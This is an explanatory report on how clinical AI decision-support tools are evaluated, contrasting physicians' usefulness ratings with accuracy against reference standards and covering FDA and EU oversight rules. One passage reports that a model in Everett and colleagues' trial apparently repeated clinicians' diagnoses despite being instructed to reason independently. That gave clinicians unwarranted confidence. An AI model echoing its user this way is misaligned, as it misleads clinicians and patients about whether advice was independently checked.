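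An answer counted as correct if it matched the treatment in the patient's record. Two senior stroke clinicians independently checked that this treatment followed guidelines, which makes it less likely that a hospital's mistake was used as the correct answer. They discussed the cases they disagreed on or found ambiguous, and decided together which to include. This may have removed some cases where the best treatment was debatable, so the results apply best to fairly clear cases.

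The framework raised the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 68.5% to 83.0%, and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 46.4% to 54.1%. Even a useless tool that recommended standard medical treatment to everyone would have been right 51% of the time, because 981 of the 1,920 cases from hospital archives and published reports had that treatment. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than that on its own and only slightly better with the framework.

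Unlike the MATEC study, this one can show whether the added agents helped. Yan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the framework. On average, the four diagnostic steps added 6.3 percentage points compared with asking for a direct answer, the fixed list of options added 3.8, and the summary added 0.6. Some of the overall gain may come from easier marking, because the models without the framework answered in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret.

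Twelve physicians then chose treatments for 161 new patients, some with the AI's recommendation and reasoning and some without. The reference standard was the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team. Physicians' decisions were correct 73.1% of the time without the AI and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the two expert specialists showed no statistically significant gain. The physicians rated the AI's help 3.85 out of 5 on average. A survey would have produced only this rating, which is not enough to tell how many more decisions were correct or who benefited.

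The gain is probably less certain than the paper suggests. It reports an odds ratio of 2.86, with a 95% interval from 2.27 to 3.60, and states that a single physician evaluated each case. That would give only 161 decisions, and the interval should then run from about 1.2 to 6.7. The published interval is consistent with roughly 2,000 decisions, about as many as 12 physicians would make if each judged every case.

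The study collected both safety ratings and error counts. The best version of the tool averaged 4.36 out of 5 for clinical safety, yet 10.9% of its answers contained a hallucination and 14.7% an omission. Someone deciding whether to use the tool would learn more from the error counts.

### Agreement with cancer boards

At many hospitals, specialists such as surgeons, oncologists and radiologists meet as a tumour board to discuss difficult cancer cases. The board's decision can serve as a standard for treatment questions that have no textbook answer. *Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of several AI systems with the decisions of real boards. Systems in which agents took specialist roles and talked to one another came closest to those decisions.

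This is evidence of agreement with the board, which is slightly different from accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that such cases often have several valid treatments, so a tool may disagree with the board and still give good advice. It may also agree with the board when the board is wrong.

A record of the discussion can help with the first problem because it may show whether the board was sure of its decision. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) provides 611 cases from 12,534 minutes of meetings on YouTube, with transcripts and each board's consensus. It tested 14 models and found substantial limitations. An evaluator could use the transcripts to score firm decisions separately from those that divided the board. However, the meetings that hospitals choose to publish probably include more unusual or instructive cases than ordinary meetings do.

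By contrast, *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) relied on scores from three senior oncologists, who didn't know which system had written each report. They scored the multi-agent tool more than 0.8 points higher than the baseline on a five-point scale. The largest gain was in the logic of its reasoning, which the oncologists thought closely resembled how a human board works. This is encouraging, but a report can resemble a board's work and still recommend a treatment the board would have rejected. Comparing the tool's recommendations with boards' recorded decisions would show how often this happens.

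### Five measures of one tool

Hospitals use order sets, which are prepared lists of drugs, tests and other orders for a particular situation, such as recovery from a knee replacement. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, built a tool that suggests improvements to these lists. They altered 45 order sets, removing one correct drug from each and adding one unrelated drug, to see whether the tool would suggest reversing the changes. They then collected its suggestions for nine unaltered order sets.

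| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing drugs that the tool suggested restoring | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Unrelated drugs that it suggested removing | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Suggestions that physicians rated 4 or 5 for accuracy | 54% |
| Suggestions that matched past ordering | 44 of 96 (46%) |
| Suggestions that physicians rated 4 or 5 for usefulness | 19% |

The first two figures have a clear standard because the researchers planted the errors themselves. But they also used these 45 order sets to refine the tool's instructions, so the tool might do worse on new ones. An unrelated drug is probably easier to spot than one that has gone out of date. Finding planted errors also doesn't show how many of the tool's other suggestions are wrong.

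Past ordering is an independent standard, but it measures what clinicians usually do. A suggestion to add a drug counted as a match if clinicians at the hospital ordered that drug especially often when they used the order set. By this standard, a valuable new treatment that few of these clinicians had adopted would count as a bad suggestion. The result also depends on the cut-off for "especially often", and only 19% of suggestions matched with a stricter one.

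The three physicians who rated the suggestions also co-wrote the paper, and their scores differed significantly. In 44 ratings, one of them gave a 4 where another gave a 2. Their ratings still suggest that many accurate suggestions weren't worth acting on, which the other measures can't show. An evaluator who had only the 91% would have a very different impression of the tool from one who had only the 19%.

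### The best parts didn't make the best system

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used confirmed diagnoses to test how well AI agents work together. The cases came from 2,400 real patients who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). They divided diagnosis into three tasks: choosing tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease.

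Researchers tried eight models on half the cases and built a "best of breed" system from the top model for each task. On the other half, this system interpreted 85.5% of laboratory values correctly. It beat 20 of the 25 other multi-agent systems at choosing tests and 19 at interpreting results. But it named the right disease in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the top multi-agent systems. On diagnosis, it beat only 2 of the other multi-agent systems and 1 of the 8 single models.

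Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that made the diagnoses, had been right 78% of the time when it did all three tasks itself. It apparently did worse when it used information from other models. Bedi and colleagues conclude that developers need to consider how information passes between agents and whether the agents are compatible.

A physician who reviewed this system's work might well have rated it highly, because its tests were well chosen and its readings mostly correct. Checking its work against guidelines could also have misled an evaluator. The researchers scored each system's choice of tests by how much of the guidelines' advice it covered relative to the number of tests it ordered. Across all 34 systems, this score had no detectable relationship with diagnostic accuracy (correlation of −0.06).

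The models are old, and every patient had one of four diseases, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current tool would perform in a real emergency department. The study is still a good reason to test the whole system, even if each agent has passed its own test.

### Errors that aren't on the page

An expert panel can also prepare a standard for advice that involves many decisions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, took 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, they listed plausible actions for the physician, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Specialists rated how appropriate each of the 4,249 actions was and how much harm could result from taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one.

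The ratings apply to the actions themselves, so the researchers can use them to score any tool's advice, regardless of how well it is written. The models they tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37%. Teams of AI agents did better than general-purpose models working alone.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are hard for raters to notice, but with a prepared list, a grader only has to check whether the advice includes each necessary action. However, the list may leave out good options that the panel didn't think of.

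### The case for expert judgement

Many treatment questions have no agreed answer. For these, a recorded decision or a panel's answer key is itself only expert opinion, so having experts rate the advice directly may be just as sound. Experts can also notice problems that a simple answer key would miss.

A test that checks only the diagnosis would have missed two problems that physicians raised in *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 37 physicians assessed analyses of nine cases by six language models and by other physicians. One assessor objected that a model had recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have coped. Another criticised a recommendation of high-dose diuretics for a severely malnourished patient with tuberculosis.

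The physicians scored each analysis on seven qualities, including diagnostic accuracy, reasoning and treatment. Xu and colleagues combined these scores into a measure of perceived capability, giving more weight to the qualities that best predicted how physicians ranked the analyses. They compared this measure with each model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnostic questions from real cases. More accurate models generally had higher perceived capability, though it seemed to differ less among the most accurate models.

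If that pattern is real, physicians' scores are least useful for choosing between the best tools. But six models are too few to be sure. The researchers report that their curve explains 97% of the variation, though a flexible curve can fit six points closely even if the underlying relationship is weak.

This is some of the best evidence that physicians' scores can track accuracy, but the physicians could see reference answers beside each analysis. The researchers had also given all the analyses a similar writing style, and the scale had clear descriptions of the scores. For diagnosis, a 1 meant a severe error that would lead to serious harm, a 3 meant an inaccurate diagnosis in the right direction, and a 5 meant completely correct. MATEC's physicians had no reference answers, so this result doesn't show that their ratings track accuracy.

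The AI Consilium benchmark uses similar safeguards for second opinions, which cover management and safety as well as diagnosis. Six physicians graded reports on published cases in their own fields without knowing how the reports were produced. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. A report containing a made-up important fact about the patient, such as a test result, got 0 for factual accuracy. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relied on that fact, that part could score no higher than 1.

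Rules like this distinguish expert grading from a user's impression by requiring graders to mark down an answer even if they find it convincing.

Bokov and colleagues used the physicians' scores to calibrate an automated judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. It gave 90% of the reports full marks for coherent reasoning, but 63% of its scores for the final conclusion were 0 or 1. This suggests that a well-reasoned report can still reach a poor conclusion. But the judge was least reliable when scoring conclusions, where its scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points. Giving every report a 1.5 would have been more accurate, with an average error of at most 1.5 points.

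The agents unanimously accepted the draft report in 97.8% of the discussions, so their agreement was little help in telling good reports from bad ones and could not replace grading.

Because models can learn published answers in training, Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private. When they deliberately exposed two models to the answers for the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. An evaluator can also hold back some cases and check whether the tool does noticeably worse on them.

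OpenAI's HealthBench breaks expert judgement into about 48,000 criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations. The language model GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets the criteria, which makes it possible to grade thousands of replies by computer. DR. INFO's score of 0.68 came from the 1,000 hardest conversations, on which Corga da Silva and colleagues list a score of 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores separate the two systems much more clearly than a survey can when nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5.

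GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is only partly reassuring, because *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that physicians were split on whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good replies and disagreed more about borderline ones.

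### When the tool knows more than its graders

Expert judgement becomes a less reliable standard as tools overtake the experts. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, newer models scored higher than physicians without any editing. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on a harder test, HealthBench Professional, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI designed the test and makes the tool, but about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the tool.

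Physicians can set a test on which a tool outscores them, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, especially for several physicians working together. A physician who rates advice alone doesn't have the advantage of working in a group.

Physicians may also reject advice that is better than their own. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. The AI improved their plans, but they often left out its good recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If physicians also rate such recommendations poorly, a tool could get lower ratings for correct advice that they didn't know.

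An expert panel can make the same mistake when it writes the answer key. Suppose a panel's answers are right in 90 of 100 cases.

| Tool | Answers that are correct | Answers that match the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 90 |
| Repeats all of the panel's answers | 90 | 100 |

When the panel used as the reference standard makes mistakes, a less accurate tool can score higher than a more accurate one. Comparison with the panel also can't show that a tool is more accurate than the panel, because the tool is marked wrong whenever it is right and the panel is wrong. If the panel is right 90% of the time, the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the tool's score can be calculated with the equation for the share of answers that imperfect raters accept. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 90%, and a tool that is right 95% of the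 time would score only 86%.

The disagreement in HealthBench gives a rough idea of how low the cap can be. If two physicians each make independent mistakes on a share e of the criteria, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. To match HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5%, e must be about 13%, so even a perfect judge would agree with either physician only about 87% of the time. The real figure could differ because some cases had more than two graders and some criteria may have no right answer.

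A larger panel raises the cap only if its members make different mistakes. Whatever the panel's size, an evaluator can check several things without knowing the best treatment:

- whether the patient facts in the advice match the chart
- whether the doses are safe and the drugs compatible, according to a drug reference
- whether the cited sources exist and support the advice
- whether the advice stays the same when irrelevant details of the case change.

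Wu and colleagues tested the last of these with 1,000 variants of their cases. Physicians changed details that should not have affected the right recommendation, but every model did worse on the variants. If a tool gives incompatible advice for two versions of a case that need the same treatment, at least one answer must be wrong. An evaluator can count these contradictions without knowing which answer is wrong, but the count is only a minimum number of errors because consistent advice can also be wrong.

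When a tool disagrees with the panel, a second panel can compare the two answers and the evidence for each, without knowing which came from the tool. The evaluator should report the tool's score before and after this review. The second panel should also review a random sample of cases where the tool and the first panel agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the tool's score, because some of its apparent errors may turn out to be correct, while errors it shares with the first panel stay hidden. A persuasive wrong answer could also win over the second panel, so a later test result or a confirmed diagnosis is a better way to settle the dispute where one is available.

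## Decide what usefulness ratings can support and what must be reported

A reference standard can show that a tool is right without showing that anyone would want to use it. If a program takes four minutes to produce a care plan that a physician could write in three, the physician will probably stop opening it, however good the plan is. Users are the obvious people to ask about problems like this. Their ratings and comments are good evidence about:

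- faults in the interface, such as a confusing label or a warning that is easy to miss
- fit with the working day, for instance whether there is time to read the output between patients
- willingness to try the tool at all.

Ratings can also show that accurate advice isn't worth having, as they did for many suggestions from Liu and colleagues' order-set tool. Written comments help more than scores here, because a developer can't tell from a 2 out of 5 what to fix.

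Good usefulness ratings are a reason to run the next study, but they don't show that the advice is correct or that clinicians make better decisions with it. Either of those can also be true without the other.

### Good advice doesn't always improve decisions

The trial mentioned at the start, in which a language model outscored the physicians who had access to it, is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had their usual resources, and some also had the model. Access to the model raised scores by only 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8), although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

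One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to question the model effectively. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), therefore instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then write a synthesis that listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy physicians used this version on the earlier trial's cases, with the same marking scheme. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

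Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, measured accuracy and opinions. They asked 42 orthopaedic physicians in China to diagnose 40 rare diseases from written descriptions, first alone and then with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The table compares the three studies, using medians for Goh and colleagues and averages for the others. Li and colleagues counted correct diagnoses, while the other two studies scored diagnostic reasoning as a whole.

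| Study and group | Model alone | Clinicians without it | Clinicians with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 87% | 75% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career physicians | 90% | 42% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | 90% | 59% | 83% |

The models scored about the same throughout, but the clinicians gained between 2 and 27 points. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a tool's accuracy how much it will help.

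The larger gains need some caution. Everett and colleagues took their 75% baseline from the clinician-first group's first answers, so that group's gain includes any improvement that a second look would have brought without AI. They credit the new workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial, which is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI. In their trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Li and colleagues' physicians saw the same cases twice on one day and could not consult books or websites, which probably makes the model look more helpful than it would be in a clinic.

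Even so, Li and colleagues' physicians often failed to use correct advice. They gave 1,680 pairs of answers, and in 437 pairs both answers were wrong. Claude's leading diagnosis was wrong in four of the 40 cases, which can explain at most 168 of the 437. So at least 269 times, a physician had the correct diagnosis at the top of the list and still gave a wrong one. Some of these may have been near misses, because the researchers also marked a diagnosis wrong if it was too broad or too narrow.

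### Good ratings don't show who benefited

In both groups of Everett and colleagues' study, at least 95% of participants enjoyed working with the tool, found the collaboration valuable and said they would use it in their daily work.

These answers would not have helped anyone choose between the two workflows. The model-first group scored about 9 points higher than the clinician-first group (95% interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that matter most for a patient. Yet 96% of one group and 95% of the other said they would use the tool daily. The survey also did not show that the AI sometimes made physicians' decisions worse. In the clinician-first group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis but fell in 12 (8% of all cases).

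Li and colleagues directly tested whether physicians who rated the AI tool more highly also gained more accuracy. After the second round, the physicians answered eight questions on a five-point scale, and most items averaged between "agree" and "strongly agree". The correlation between a physician's average rating and their gain in accuracy was −0.06 (P = 0.71). With 42 physicians, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.25, so a strong link is unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one. A link would also have been hard to detect because nearly all the physicians liked the tool and all of them improved, by between 17.5 and 35 points, which left little variation in either measure.

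The eight questions covered topics as different as trust, safety and workload, but physicians who gave a high score on one tended to give high scores on the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.90). Li and colleagues warn that a high alpha, which researchers often present as a sign of a good questionnaire, may instead reflect a halo effect.

The satisfied users in these studies had at least mostly improved, but in Biro and colleagues' study, most physicians called the AI's drafts safe after failing to correct dangerous errors in them.

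### Check what users say against what they do

Even on questions that users are well placed to answer, records of what happened can add a lot.

**Time** is the simplest example. The physicians in Li and colleagues' study rated the workload favourably, but nobody timed them, so the ratings show only that the extra reading didn't feel like a burden. Everett and colleagues timed their participants, who took 631 seconds per case in the model-first group and 688 in the clinician-first group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

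Users can also miss faults in the interface. Everett and colleagues found from the transcripts that the model had not displayed its synthesis in 10% of the clinician-first cases. The synthesis was the main feature of the design, yet 95% of the clinician-first group said the tool provided a valuable collaborative experience. Some of them may not have known that anything was missing.

The transcripts also suggested that the model was repeating some of what clinicians had told it, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore the clinician's answer while forming its own. In a sample of 29 cases where the model had already seen that answer, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 of them. In 29 matching cases where the model went first, this happened once. In the clinician-first group, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own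 list of diagnoses. A second opinion copied from the first doesn't justify extra confidence, and readers can't tell copying from real agreement by looking at usefulness ratings.

It is harder to establish whether ratings predict later use. About 67 of Everett and colleagues' 70 participants said they would use the tool in their daily job, but they had volunteered for a paid one-hour session in a study of AI, and the trial did not check whether they later used the tool at work. Because nearly everyone said yes, the answers also couldn't have predicted which of those people would go on to use it. Behaviour already varied during the session. A third of the clinician-first group typed nothing to the AI beyond what the instructions required, compared with 11% of the model-first group. The clinician-first participants who did this all still changed some answers after reading the AI's analysis.

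Physicians who rate a tool highly in a study may not use it much in practice. In the live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients described earlier, clinicians used few of the drafts. An evaluator who wants to measure adoption should ask a question whose answer can be checked, such as "On how many of your next ten shifts will you use this?", and compare the answers with the tool's usage logs a few weeks later. Heavy use, like high ratings, wouldn't show that the advice was accurate.

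### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose. They don't set a minimum level of performance for a tool, so a study can follow one closely and still provide no evidence of accuracy.

Ratings alone would not satisfy DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early clinical trials of AI decision support. They could provide part of the evidence on human factors and some on clinical utility, but a team would need another way to find and count errors in order to report on safety.

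Two other guidelines apply more specifically to language models. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or test these models in health care, and CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. A study that collected only ratings could probably follow much of either checklist by describing its raters, cases and questions honestly. But ratings alone would not be enough if the paper claimed that the tool was accurate. The authors would have to report that they judged its performance by asking users for their opinions, so readers would at least know what kind of evidence was behind the claim.

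### What US and EU rules ask for

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the latest US guidance, issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. It is not binding. It explains which decision support counts as a medical device and so comes under the Food and Drug Administration's oversight. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
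2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It states that the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. FDA therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. A commercial version of MATEC would probably be a device too, since sepsis treatment is urgent, although FDA's example concerns alarms and not care plans.

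Ratings alone would not satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software and the results of the clinical studies that validated it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data for users, and says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

User studies are therefore still useful, but they should test whether clinicians can review a recommendation. An evaluator could remove a laboratory result from a case and see whether clinicians notice that the advice no longer has a sound basis. A high score for "I understood the reasoning" would be much weaker evidence, since most of the physicians in Hussain's study could not describe what they had just read.

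The exemption also doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that FDA had added conditions with no basis in the law and was holding back new tools. They may have been right about the law, but exempt software doesn't need FDA clearance before it reaches clinicians, so a hospital's own evaluation could be the only independent check on its advice.

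Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

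Ratings alone would not satisfy Article 14 either, because a physician can be very satisfied with a system without being able to tell when to overrule it. A questionnaire could show whether overseers know about automation bias, but knowing about it offers limited protection, as Lyell and colleagues found when they warned their students. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Planting errors in a realistic setting would test oversight better than a questionnaire would.

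These requirements are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. How the Act treats medical devices could still change. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on reforming the device rules on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

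### How to write up the results

A paper should call a tool accurate only if someone has checked its answers against a reference standard. If nobody has, the paper can still report physicians' ratings, as long as it says the answers were not checked. For MATEC, two sentences would have been enough: "All ten physicians rated the tool's accuracy 4 or 5 out of 5. We did not check its recommendations against known correct answers."

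A fuller study should give accuracy, ratings and use their own numbers, and state which results it did not measure. It should also report how the raters responded to planted errors, so that readers can judge how much their approval is worth. The results paragraph for an invented sepsis tool might read:

> We sampled 200 cases at random from one year's admissions, and three specialists who had not seen the tool's output wrote an answer key for them. The tool's recommendation was correct in 168 cases (84%, 95% interval 78% to 88%). Nine of its 32 errors could have caused severe harm. Separately, twelve hospital physicians with no role in developing the tool each rated 20 recommendations, including two that were deliberately wrong. They judged 203 of the 216 correct recommendations to be accurate, but also 11 of the 24 wrong ones. Ten of the twelve agreed that the tool would help in their daily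 work, one was neutral and one disagreed. Their most common complaint was that the care plans were too long. Over the next eight weeks, five of the twelve used the tool in most weeks. We did not measure whether it improved their treatment decisions or their patients' outcomes.
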